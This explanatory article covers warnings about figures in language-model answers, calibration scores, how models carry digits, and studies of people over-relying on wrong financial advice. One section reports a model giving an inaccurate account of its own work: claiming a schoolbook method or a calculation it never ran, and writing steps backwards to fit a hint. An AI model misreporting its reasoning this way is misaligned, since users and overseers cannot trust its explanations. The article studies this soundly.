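# Training models to warn users when their own numbers should not be trusted

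## What is a warning about a model's own number?

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, often include numbers in their answers, such as a loan payment, a tax bill, a drug dose, or an estimate of how long a job will take. Models still get some of these numbers wrong, and a wrong number usually looks just like a right one. A warning is a statement that a particular number may be wrong. If possible, it includes the reason and what the user should check.

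Suppose a user asks for the monthly payment on a £240,000 loan at 5% a year over 25 years. The correct answer is £1,403.02, from the standard formula for a loan with level payments, P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n), where P is the amount borrowed, r is the monthly interest rate (5% divided by 12) and n is the number of payments (300). The hard part to calculate is (1 + r)^300, which is about 3.48. A model that calculates it as 3.64 will give a payment of £1,378.79. A household that budgets with that figure will be short by £24.23 every month, or £7,269 over the 25 years. The error is hard to notice because a quick check on paper only places the payment between £1,000 (the first month's interest) and £1,800 (that interest plus a three-hundredth of the debt), and both the right and wrong answers fall within that range.

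Here are four replies the user might get:

- "Your monthly payment will be £1,378.79."
- The same sentence, with a line at the foot of the screen that appears under every answer: "The assistant can make mistakes."
- "Your monthly payment will be about £1,378.79. I worked out 300 months of compounding without a calculator, and that step may be off. Put the loan into a repayment calculator before you rely on this."
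- "Your monthly payment will be £1,403.02", after the model has passed the sum to a calculator program and received the result.

The reply with the specific warning contains the same error as the reply that states its number flatly, but its reader knows which step to doubt and how to check it in a minute.

### Warnings and disclaimers

The line at the foot of the screen is a disclaimer, a fixed notice that appears with every answer. In May 2023 every page of ChatGPT carried the notice, "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", which does not mention arithmetic. The programmer Willison (2023) quoted it in full and called it clearly inadequate. The companies' help pages give longer warnings of the same kind. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* says that the model may express high confidence in incorrect answers and asks users to check important information.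 Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses* acknowledges that Claude can write things that look correct but are very mistaken. These warnings are true, but they apply equally to £1,378.79 and £1,403.02. A user could follow them by rechecking every number, or ignore them and recheck none. Researchers have since tested such notices on users, but no experiment is needed to see that a notice that never changes cannot show which number is wrong.

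Product safety has an older standard for warnings. *Warning Labels as a Public Health Intervention*, a review of labels on tobacco, cannabis and opioid medicines, says a label should have at least a signal word, a description of the hazard or its consequences, and instructions for reducing it. In the specific warning about the loan, "may be off" acts as the signal word, the mention of compounding describes the hazard, and the suggestion to use a repayment calculator is the instruction. Unlike a cigarette label, which can go on every packet because every cigarette is harmful, a warning about a model's number is useful only if it is selective, because most of the model's numbers are fine.

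### How a model produces a number

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into chunks called tokens, each with a numerical ID from a fixed vocabulary. Anthropic's *Tokens* explains that the model's output is also a list of token IDs. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The figure £1,378.79 might be produced as six tokens: the pound sign, "1", a comma, "378", a full stop and "79". The probability of the whole figure is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text before it.

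A model can choose its output partly by chance. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved, but even at zero, identical inputs may produce different outputs, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. So two borrowers can ask the same question and get different payment figures.

A model can do real arithmetic while producing a token, and it can write out intermediate steps that later tokens build on. But the same process produces both correct and incorrect digits, and once the model has written "3.64" in its working, the rest of the calculation tends to follow from that number, whether or not it is correct.

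A model can get around this with a tool call, which is a request to an outside program such as a calculator, a code interpreter or a search engine. Anthropic's *How tool use works* stresses that the model never runs anything itself. The developer first describes the available tools and the inputs they accept. The model then writes a structured request, here perhaps the expression `240000*(0.05/12)/(1-(1+0.05/12)**-300)`. Ordinary software evaluates it, gets 1403.016, and puts the result into the conversation, where the model reads it and writes "£1,403.02". The software does the arithmetic, but the model still chooses the expression and copies the result.

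### Four origins of a number

What a useful warning says depends on where the number came from. If the model calculated it, the likely fault is a slip in a step or a wrong formula. In *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (2026) divides numerical skill into connecting a numeral with its magnitude and carrying out a procedure on it faithfully. A model can be good enough at the first to give an answer near £1,400 but not good enough at the second to reach the correct £1,403.02, which is one reason such errors are hard to spot. The warning should name the doubtful step and recommend checking it with a calculator.

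A calculator doesn't help with a number recalled from training. If the user had left out the interest rate, the model might have supplied "the average mortgage rate" from its training text. That figure may be out of date, or it may apply to another country or another kind of loan. The user needs to know what date the figure refers to and where to look up the current rate.

Estimates are different again because there may be no exact answer. Nobody can work out what the payment will be when a fixed rate runs out in five years, since it depends on future interest rates. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) repeats a standard distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge would reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty, which it would not. The compounding error is epistemic, while much of the doubt about rates five years from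 now is, for practical purposes, aleatoric. A single figure to the penny would mislead even if it turned out to be correct, so the right warning is a range together with the assumptions behind it.

The fourth origin is a tool or a document. A calculator returns the exact answer to whatever the model typed in. If the model enters the formula for one payment a year and divides the result by twelve, it gets £1,419.05, which is the wrong payment even though the arithmetic is correct. Copied figures go wrong through misreading. OpenAI's *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* mentions misunderstanding a source, mixing details from different places and filling gaps with something plausible. For figures that should come from a document, *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) counts any value in the output that cannot be traced to the input text as a hallucination, meaning fabricated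 content. A warning about a number from a tool or document should show the inputs sent to the tool, or point to the page and row, so that the user can trace the number.

Researchers often group all these failures under the term "numerical hallucination". *Benford's Curse* (2025) describes the term as having no agreed definition and covering miscounted, misquoted, swapped and invented numbers. That is too broad for warnings. One reply can also combine numbers from different origins, such as a payment calculated from a recalled rate. If the warning names the wrong origin, the user will check the part that was sound.

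### Confidence, and three ways to score it

To warn selectively, a model needs to estimate how likely each number is to be right. This estimate may come from the token probabilities, which users do not normally see, or the model may state it in words ("I am 90% sure"), which is called verbalized confidence. Either kind of estimate is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are correct.

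The table shows ten numerical answers from an imaginary model. Answer 5 is the loan payment of £1,378.79, but £1,403 would be close enough for most borrowers. Someone therefore has to decide before scoring starts how far off an answer can be and still count as right.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | right | 0.01 |
| 2 | 90% | right | 0.01 |
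| 3 | 90% | right | 0.01 |
| 4 | 90% | right | 0.01 |
| 5 (the loan) | 90% | wrong | 0.81 |
| 6 | 60% | right | 0.16 |
| 7 | 60% | right | 0.16 |
| 8 | 60% | wrong | 0.36 |
| 9 | 60% | wrong | 0.36 |
| 10 | 60% | wrong | 0.36 |

Expected calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, taken over groups of answers with similar confidence. The answers given with 90% confidence were right 80% of the time, a gap of 0.10, and those given with 60% confidence were right 40% of the time, a gap of 0.20. The two groups are the same size, so the error is 0.15. The model was overconfident in both groups.

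The Brier score treats each answer separately, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It is the average squared difference between these values and the stated confidence, so lower is better. The last column adds up to 2.25, which gives a score of 0.225. More than a third of that comes from the confident mistake about the loan. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a speaker gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an expected score of 0.24, and stating 90% gives 0.33.

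AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the confidences, not their size. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain it as a bet. If you draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence, AUROC is how often you win. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is perfect. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 of them, the wrong answer has it in 2, and the two tie in 10. Counting a tie as half a win gives 17 out of 24, or 0.71.

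These scores can disagree badly. If the same model attaches 60% to all ten answers, six of which are right, its expected calibration error falls to zero. But its AUROC drops to 0.5, because the confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones, and its Brier score worsens to 0.24. Like the disclaimer, a constant 60% doesn't show users which answers to doubt. *CALIBER* (2026) reports AUROC beside the other two scores because confidence can be well calibrated on average and still fail to distinguish successes from failures. If the model instead corrects its 90% to 80% and its 60% to 40%, the calibration error is again zero, the Brier score improves to 0.20, and AUROC stays at 0.71 because the order of the answers has not changed.

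### What the model can do, and two ways to fail

A model that has a number and some degree of confidence in it can respond in five ways. It can state the number plainly, state it with a warning, give a range such as £1,350 to £1,450, or abstain. It can also make a tool call, which adds some delay.

Definitions of abstention vary. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the subject, defines it as refusal to answer but treats it as a spectrum that includes expressing uncertainty. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models hold back on unanswerable questions, counts "I am not sure" as abstention. Under such a broad definition, the specific warning about the loan might count as abstention, even though it gives the user a figure. The narrower definition, declining to give an answer, excludes that warning. Abstaining would be a poor choice for the loan because any calculator can give the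 answer.

A model that warns can fail by staying silent on a wrong number or by warning on a right one. Suppose the model in the table warns whenever its confidence is below 80%. It gives five warnings, three on wrong answers and two on right ones, but none on the loan payment, which is also wrong. Raising the cut-off above 90% adds a warning to the loan payment, but then every answer carries one, including the six right ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense likewise write that a model that hedges on every response provides no useful signal.

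The cut-off for warning depends on how much harm each kind of failure does. Suppose a silent error does harm L, a needless warning does harm c, and a warning on a wrong number prevents the harm from the error. If p is the chance that the number is right, warning is worthwhile when (1 − p)L is greater than pc, or equivalently when p is below L/(L + c). If an error is nine times as harmful as a needless warning, the model should warn whenever p is under 90%. The rule depends on an accurate p. The model in the table would stay silent when its stated confidence is 90%, although such answers are right only 80% of the time. With corrected confidences it would warn on all ten answers, and a model in that position should use a calculator.

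### What the user does with the number

The user can also make a mistake by overrelying on the model, which means accepting a wrong answer, as the borrower does when budgeting for £1,378.79. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses the term slightly more broadly, to include handing over decisions that the user should have kept, and stresses that overreliance is a behaviour, not a feeling. Trust is the feeling, and a borrower who distrusts the assistant may still use its figure because the form is due tonight. The opposite mistake, underreliance, is rejecting a right answer, and a needless warning on the correct figure of £1,403.02 makes this more likely.

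Appropriate reliance means accepting the right answers and rejecting the wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure it, adopts a definition that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. This is more demanding than getting good results. Someone who accepts every figure from a model that is right nine times in ten will mostly do well, but they don't meet the definition because they aren't distinguishing the wrong figures from the right ones.

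## Why do language models still give wrong numbers?

A language model can get a loan payment wrong because it makes an arithmetic mistake, uses an old interest rate, misreads the question or lacks a fact the user never mentioned. How often models make such errors depends heavily on what the user asks. In a test published in September 2026, popular chatbots failed on 57% of their answers to questions about money. In another test a month later, the best system got 49 out of 50 research calculations in physics right.

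### How a model adds without a calculator

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which the model's layers update in turn. The activations at the last layer determine the probability of each possible next token. To add two numbers without a tool, a model has to represent their values and the result somewhere in these activations.

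Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, found a model that adds numbers using several circles, each like a clock face with a different number of hours. On a ten-hour clock, 4, 14 and 24 all sit at the same hour, so a position records only the last digit. When the model adds 6 and 8, their positions on this clock combine to give 4. On a five-hour clock, 6 sits at 1 and 8 sits at 3, so the sum sits at 4. On a two-hour clock, both numbers and their sum sit at 0.

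These positions all fit 14, but they also fit 4 and 24, so the model must also represent the number's rough size. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. A number's position around the coil gives the part that repeats, and its position along the coil gives its size. They propose that the models add two numbers by combining their helix positions into a position for the sum. They found strong evidence that the helix plays a causal part in addition and subtraction, and it also matters for multiplication and division.

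### Why errors are often off by one

This process tends to fail at carrying. A person adding on paper starts from the right, so they know each carry before they need it, but a model writes its answer from the left and has to write the hundreds digit before the tens and units.

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and recorded its activations as it wrote each digit. As a shorter example, suppose a user wants the total of three bills for £123, £392 and £136. The hundreds column adds up to 5, the tens column to 14 and the units column to 11. To get the hundreds digit, the model must add the carry from the tens and units columns. Together, those columns are worth 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51 hundreds. The carry is the whole-number part, 1, so the hundreds digit is 5 + 1 = 6 and the total is £651.

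Wen and colleagues call the 1.51 the carry potential. They argue that the model holds a noisy approximation of it and in effect rounds it down to get the carry. At 1.51 a little noise is harmless, since the value would have to drop below 1 or reach 2 before the carry changed. But if the last bill is £184, the correct total is £699 and the carry potential is 1.99. A slight overestimate then takes it past 2, which adds a carry that does not exist, and the model writes £799. If the bill is £185, the correct total is £700 and the potential is exactly 2.00. A slight underestimate then loses a carry, which the researchers call a leak, and the model writes £600.

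The model's risk of error can be written as a formula. Let δ be the fractional part of the carry potential and σ the standard deviation of the noise. The chance of a wrong carry is then Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ), where Q(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The left-hand term covers lost carries and the right-hand term covers invented ones. The researchers' fit to the ten-digit sums gave a σ of about 0.05, which produces these figures:

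| Bills | Correct total | Carry potential | Chance of a wrong hundreds digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| £123 + £392 + £136 | £651 | 1.51 | almost zero |
| £123 + £392 + £175 | £690 | 1.90 | 2% |
| £123 + £392 + £184 | £699 | 1.99 | 42% |
| £123 + £392 + £185 | £700 | 2.00 | 50% |

A three-digit sum is easier than a ten-digit one, so the real chances here are probably lower, though a stronger model would do better. The important result is that errors in the experiment bunched around whole-number values of the carry potential and almost vanished halfway between them. The formula fitted that pattern well, with an R² of 0.80 (1 would be a perfect fit). When Wen and colleagues pushed the activations directly towards a higher or lower carry, the digit changed as predicted, and cases near a threshold flipped under a smaller push than cases far from one.

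The model's wrong digits are often off by only one because it usually adds the column correctly but gets the carry wrong by one. In a further experiment, the researchers read the column sum and the carry from the model's activations and used them to try to correct its digits, after which 86.7% of the digits were right. Using the true carry instead raised this to 96.0%, while using the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%.

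When a digit is off by one, the number can still be far off. In the bills, the error is £100, and in the leading digit of a ten-digit number it would be a billion. The wrong total, £799, also doesn't look odd, because it has the right length and mostly the right digits.

The evidence is limited because the study deals mainly with addition and Qwen3 treats each digit as its own token. Many other models put several digits in one token, as in the "378" of the loan payment, and may handle carries in a more complicated way. A calculator eliminates this kind of slip. When a model without one writes a wrong digit, its activations often still contain the correct digit, which is why other researchers have tried to detect errors from the activations.

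### The method a model describes may not be the one it used

When a user doubts a total, asking the model how it got there is natural but may not help much, and research by Anthropic shows why.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, produced its answers. They built a stand-in for the model from parts with recognisable functions, called features, and followed how the features influenced one another. They then tested their account by suppressing or swapping the same features in the real model.

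Researchers found that Claude used two parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the answer. The other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer must end in 5. If the estimate is about 92, the nearest number ending in 5 is 95, the correct answer. Under this scheme, a bad estimate would give 85 or 105, and the last digit would still be right.

The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical measurements, it helped predict that a period of about 39 minutes starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. In an academic citation, it helped produce the year 1995 for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960 (1959 + 36 = 1995). When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the year changed to 1998. The model had calculated at least part of a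 date that a reader would assume it had remembered, so readers can't always tell from the output whether a number was recalled or calculated.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in school, including carrying the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of the work for general readers, suggests this is because the model learned to explain sums from explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do sums by itself.

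The summary also describes a worse case, in which Claude was asked for the cosine of a large number and sometimes wrote that it had run a calculation, though the researchers could find no trace of one. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and produced steps that led to the hint. For an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the steps it wrote matched its internal computation.

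These are selected examples from one old model. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. The model could therefore have done a calculation that the method missed. But one clear case is enough to show that a model can give a correct answer and a false account of how it got there.

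A language model can write workings that are just as neat when the result is wrong, so neat workings are weak evidence that a figure is right. They are still useful, because a user can check any line with a calculator, and writing them before the answer can improve the answer.

The same doubt applies to the explanation inside a warning, such as the one about compounding in the loan example. The claim that the model used no calculator is easy to confirm, because a tool call would leave a record in the conversation. The claim about which step went wrong is less certain, but the advice to run the whole loan through a repayment calculator is useful even if that claim is wrong.

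### Correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs

Many numbers are wrong even though the arithmetic is right. The model may use an outdated tax threshold or interest rate from its training data, or apply the current rule without accounting for a change that is about to take effect. Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time*, a report on the September test, lists ignored tax changes and made-up rules among the models' faults.

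A model can also misread the question. Suppose the borrower asks for a 25-year loan and the model uses 30 years, a common term in its training text. It would then answer £1,288.37 instead of £1,403.02, even if all its arithmetic were correct. Strong models make mistakes of this kind on much harder problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on research problems in physics. On one problem, Claude Opus 5.5 used starting values from a related published paper, although the question specified different ones. On another, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 applied a paper's five-dimensional formulas to a four-dimensional problem. In a set of linked problems, GLM 5.3 made an early sign error that carried through to the rest.

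Models also give wrong numbers when users leave out relevant facts. If the lender adds a £1,500 fee to the loan, the payment rises to about £1,412. A model can't include the fee if the user doesn't mention it, though it could reply with a question about fees. Training can make this problem worse, because grading that rewards guessing makes a model more likely to give a figure when it should reply with a question.

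Finally, the number a model gives depends partly on chance. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, gave seven recent models the same prompt twice, asking how much of a household's savings should go into stocks. The recommended share changed by an average of 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the model. A user who asks only once sees no sign that the figure could have been different.

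### How often answers about money fail

The 57% figure comes from *Artificial Authority* (2026) by Saturn, a British financial technology firm that sells AI to financial advisers. Saturn serves more than 750 advice firms, according to Randall's *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (2026). It therefore has a commercial interest in showing that the public should not rely on general chatbots for advice, and its chief executive used the results to call for regulation. The results may still be right, but this is a good reason to look closely at how Saturn marked the answers.

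Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions five times each, for a total of 10,890 answers. The questions covered subjects such as debt, student loans, mortgages, pensions and inheritance tax. The average pass rate, excluding one retired model, was 43%. To pass, an answer had to include every figure, rule, warning and deadline the markers required, so an answer with the correct tax bill but a missing deadline failed, just as one with the wrong tax bill did. Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026) reported all these failures as wrong answers.

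Randall gives shares for four types of failure. The table multiplies them by 57% to get rough shares of all answers, assuming each failed answer counts under only one type. The last row is the remainder.

| Type of failure | Share of failures | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Left out a required figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10.5% |
| Incomplete in some other way | 37.1% | 21.1% |
| Made-up rule | 6.1% | 3.5% |
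| Out-of-date rule | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Everything else | 36.1% | 20.6% |

More than half of the failures were omissions, so "57% wrong" is a poor description of the result. Actuarial Post also mentions calculation errors, which must fall under "everything else" along with any other faults Saturn counted there. So at most about a fifth of the answers, and probably fewer, failed mainly because of a miscalculation. This breakdown doesn't show how often a figure was wrong, because an answer that failed as incomplete may also have contained a wrong figure.

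Even on the easiest questions, which covered general financial knowledge and needed no calculation, the models passed only 54% of the time. They passed 12% of the time on hard questions, which combined several tax rules and asked for precise figures.

The choice of model made a large difference. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. The best performer, Claude Opus 5 with its reasoning mode on, passed 61% of the time overall but failed two thirds of the hard questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a free model, failed 82% of the time.

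In most of the costly mistakes that Actuarial Post describes, the model got a rule wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 made a pension tax error that could have left a saver with a £17,500 charge. A Claude model told a graduate moving abroad that student loan repayments could stop, based on a rule that does not exist. A Gemini model said that a mortgage payment holiday would not harm the borrower's credit score, when it could. Some models advised people in debt to pay off the debt with the highest interest rate before rent and council tax, which could have led to eviction.

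A warning could help with some of these problems, such as a pension allowance that the model gives from memory. But a warning can't flag a deadline that the answer never mentions, so much of what Saturn found needs more complete answers instead. According to Randall, the wrong answers came in the same fluent, authoritative tone as the right ones, so users had no clear signal of which to check.

### Investment advice that hangs on one answer

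Some financial questions have no single right answer, and a precise figure given in reply can have very little support. When a client asks how much to put in stocks, an adviser will usually ask how much risk the client is willing to take. People don't answer this consistently. In a US survey, 41% of households chose a different answer on a four-level scale when interviewers asked them again two years later.

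Bakshi and colleagues used those real answers to test the models. For each of 800 households, they gave every model two profiles with the same age, income and wealth. Only the year of the risk answer differed, 2007 in one profile and 2009 in the other. The recommended share of stocks moved by an average of 10 to 16 percentage points across all 800 households, and by 24 to 35 points among those whose answer had changed. For someone with $100,000 to invest, the larger shift is $24,000 to $35,000. Repeating a prompt moved the share by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

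The advice should change somewhat with a person's attitude to risk, but how much depends on how reliable one answer is. The correlation between the two survey answers was 0.47, and the other facts in the profile accounted for 0.21 of the variation in the answers. A standard formula for unreliable measurements gives (0.47 − 0.21)/(1 − 0.21) = 0.33, so when someone's answer moves by one level, the best estimate of their real attitude should move by only a third of a level. The models reacted about as strongly as they did when the prompt told them that the answer was very reliable, although the two Claude models reacted somewhat less. Discounting the answer properly would have cut the swings in the advice by a factor of 2.4 to 3.3.

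This calculation assumes that the model's response to a "very reliable" answer shows how attitude should affect advice by the model's own standard. Some households may really have changed their minds, especially since the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews. But the swings were about as large in a separate group of people who answered twice, six months apart, with no crisis in between. Bakshi and colleagues do not claim that the models give worse advice than people do, and they did not measure harm.

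An earlier study, *One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026), helps explain the swings. Ross and Lo gave 1,000 invented client profiles to GPT-4o and three models from the GPT-5.4 family, and asked each model to build a portfolio from 20 products. They fitted simple statistical models to work out which facts about the client had driven the result. For most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, and income for very little. For the full-size GPT-5.4, the weight was spread more evenly across the client facts.

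Ross and Lo argue that a client's portfolio should depend on more than one fact, though they don't say what the right portfolio was for any client. Web search helped only in part. It made GPT-4o's choices about cash and savings depend less on a single fact, but its choices about shares depend more on one. With search, the GPT-5.4 models gave different clients more similar portfolios.

A user would struggle to notice this, because the reply may mention the client's age, income and plans and still recommend a figure that comes almost entirely from one box on a form. In a useful warning, the model would disclose this and give the figure it would have recommended if the client had chosen the neighbouring answer.

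A general caution can distort the number itself, so its wording needs care. When Bakshi and colleagues told the models that risk answers are unreliable, the recommended share of stocks for clients who wanted no risk at all rose from 4% to 22%. Asking a clarifying question worked better. In a scripted test, one such question cut the average swing from 33.5 points to 1.9 when the client corrected the answer, and the advice still changed when the client confirmed a real change of mind.

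### Physics problems with one right answer

The results in physics look very different. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems from researchers in many areas of theoretical physics. A world expert would need about a day or less to solve a typical one, and a specialist in a neighbouring field would need considerably longer. Each problem had an answer, usually a number, that a program could check and that was hard to guess. GPT-6 Astra, working in OpenAI's coding tool Codex with web access, solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Without web access, it solved 46.

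The researchers initially marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers as wrong, which would have lowered its score. When they consulted the experts who had set those problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the model's answer was correct in every case. The one problem it failed, which no other system solved either, required finding an equation that would produce a given curve and involved some play on the terms of the question. The researchers ran the full test only once per system, so small differences between scores may be due to chance.

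A model can do well in physics while others fail most questions about pensions, and much of the gap comes from how the answers were marked. A physics answer was marked right if its final result was right, while an answer in Saturn's test had to get everything right. Suppose a question has eight required points, and a model has a 90% chance of covering each one, independently of the others. It will cover all eight about 43% of the time (0.9^8). These numbers are invented, and their match with Saturn's average is a coincidence, but the example shows how a fairly reliable model can fail most of a strict test.

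The physics problems also included nearly all the information the models needed. Two of the questions left a convention open, and Chandra and colleagues accepted the systems' different choices. Questions about money often depend on facts that only the user knows and on rules that change from year to year, whereas the formulas of physics stay the same. Finance itself is not the obstacle. NYU Stern's *AI Passes Wall Street's Toughest Exam* reports that models have passed the final level of the Chartered Financial Analyst exam, a demanding professional exam whose questions supply the necessary facts.

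The physics systems could also write and run programs, even without web access, and could spend up to eight hours on most problems. A program that does the sums won't lose a carry, so the result is weak evidence of how well GPT-6 Astra adds without running code.

The two tests also used different models. Saturn's average includes cheap and free models, and its best performer, Claude Opus 5, is an earlier version than the one in the physics test, Claude Opus 5.5. Weaker models did much worse in physics too. With web access, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34 of the 50 problems (68%) and GLM 5.3 solved 21 (42%).

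Calculating the payment on a £240,000 loan at 5% over 25 years is closer to the physics problems, because the question contains everything the formula needs. A good model with a calculator should get it right. "Can I afford this mortgage?" is closer to Saturn's questions, and a warning about the model's arithmetic would lead the user to check the part of the answer least likely to be wrong.

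## How readily do people rely on wrong numbers in financial and technical advice?

Most people accept a wrong answer from an AI system when nothing marks it as doubtful. In one experiment, participants followed a chatbot's wrong advice 80% of the time. Programmers and engineering students did better when their task was to look for mistakes, but they still missed about half. Most of the errors in these experiments were in puzzles, code or travel plans, not loan payments or tax bills, so the results may not fully apply to numbers in everyday advice.

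### People follow wrong answers almost as often as right ones

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. On this test's questions, the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult a chatbot, but they did not know that the researchers had set it to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one (Wharton Executive Education, 2026).

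In an experiment with 359 people, participants followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. If a chatbot is wrong 20% of the time and its users accept answers at these rates, about 18% of the answers they accept will still be wrong.

Some of these people might have got the puzzle wrong without help. But Shaw and Nave also found that faulty advice lowered accuracy, and that using the chatbot made people more confident even after errors.

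AI advice also makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In one of the five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could consult it. In another, access to AI cut the share of right answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76. The effect was just as strong when the advice appeared on screen without anyone asking for it.

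These results apply best to figures that a model recalls, such as an average mortgage rate, because a user can't work them out by calculation, any more than the colour of a uniform. They apply less well to figures such as a loan payment, which a user can calculate if they doubt the model's answer.

### Choosing a fund on bad advice

In the financial experiment closest to that situation, participants could calculate the right answer. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked 2,100 people to invest in an imaginary stock index over six periods. Each person first decided how much to invest per period, up to 100 units of experimental money, and then chose between two funds that tracked the index. Fund A charged 2 units per payment and 9% of the final value, while Fund B charged 6 units per payment and 3% of the final value.

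For someone investing 45 units per period, fund A keeps (45 − 2) × 0.91 = 39.13 units of each payment, before any growth, and fund B keeps (45 − 6) × 0.97 = 37.83. The index multiplies both by the same amount, so A is better whatever the market does. For someone investing 100 units, B is better because it keeps 91.18 units and A keeps 89.18. B becomes the better fund when the payment is above about 67 units.

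Of the participants who received no advice, 64% chose the better fund. A second group exchanged up to ten messages with GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model that the researchers had told to promote a randomly chosen fund. In a third group, each investor took advice from another participant, who earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund the adviser had to promote.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
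|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Another participant | 80% | 49% |

Bad advice from the chatbot therefore left people far worse off than no advice. Participants who used the bank's chatbot knew the bank might profit from their choice, but they were no harder to persuade. Human advisers had less influence, toward both good and bad choices. The gap was narrower, but remained, in a smaller test with people who worked as financial advisers.

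The chatbot was instructed to argue for the worse fund, so this is a harsher test than an honest mistake would be. When Greubel and colleagues asked the same model which fund was better, it was right 99% of the time. But most participants failed to catch the bad advice, even though they had everything they needed to do so.

### Satisfied users with poor advice

Users may be as satisfied with bad financial advice as with good advice. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, recruited 64 people at a university and analysed the results of 60. Each participant read a short story about a fictional investor, then played that investor in a conversation with an AI adviser. The adviser asked about the investor's preferences and discussed four stocks, which the participant then ranked. The researchers planted no errors, but the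 adviser ran on Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model, and made many mistakes on its own.

The researchers compared each ranking with a financial expert's, using a correlation that is 1 when the orders match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Rankings made with an adviser that ignored the investor's preferences averaged 0.11. When the adviser used those preferences, the average was 0.48 if it had understood more than half of them and −0.23 if it had not, so rankings made with a misinformed adviser tended to run against the investor's interests.

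Participants hardly noticed the difference between the two advisers. They rated both 5.69 out of 7 on average for knowledge of the stocks, and only one of seven questions, whether the adviser provided the financial knowledge they needed, showed a clear difference. In a second comparison, participants were more willing to use an adviser with an outgoing personality than a conscientious one (5.5 against 4.9), although their rankings with the outgoing adviser were further from the expert's (0.12 against 0.26). With about 30 people in each comparison, the difference in rankings could easily be due to chance.

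The −0.23 also needs caution because some participants confused growth stocks with value stocks when they described what they wanted, which could have distorted their rankings whatever the adviser said. The conclusion about ratings is safer. Takayanagi and colleagues attribute that result to inexperience, since their users lacked the knowledge to judge the advice.

A much larger experiment by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority supports the same conclusion. In *Money talks*, Ahmed, Almond and colleagues (2025) asked 9,305 adults to play a saver who could put away £200 a month for a year and wanted the best interest rate. The right choice out of four was a regular saver account. One group read ordinary questions and answers written by people, another had both these and a chatbot, and a third had only the chatbot. The chatbot gave scripted answers that a language model had written and staff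 had reviewed.

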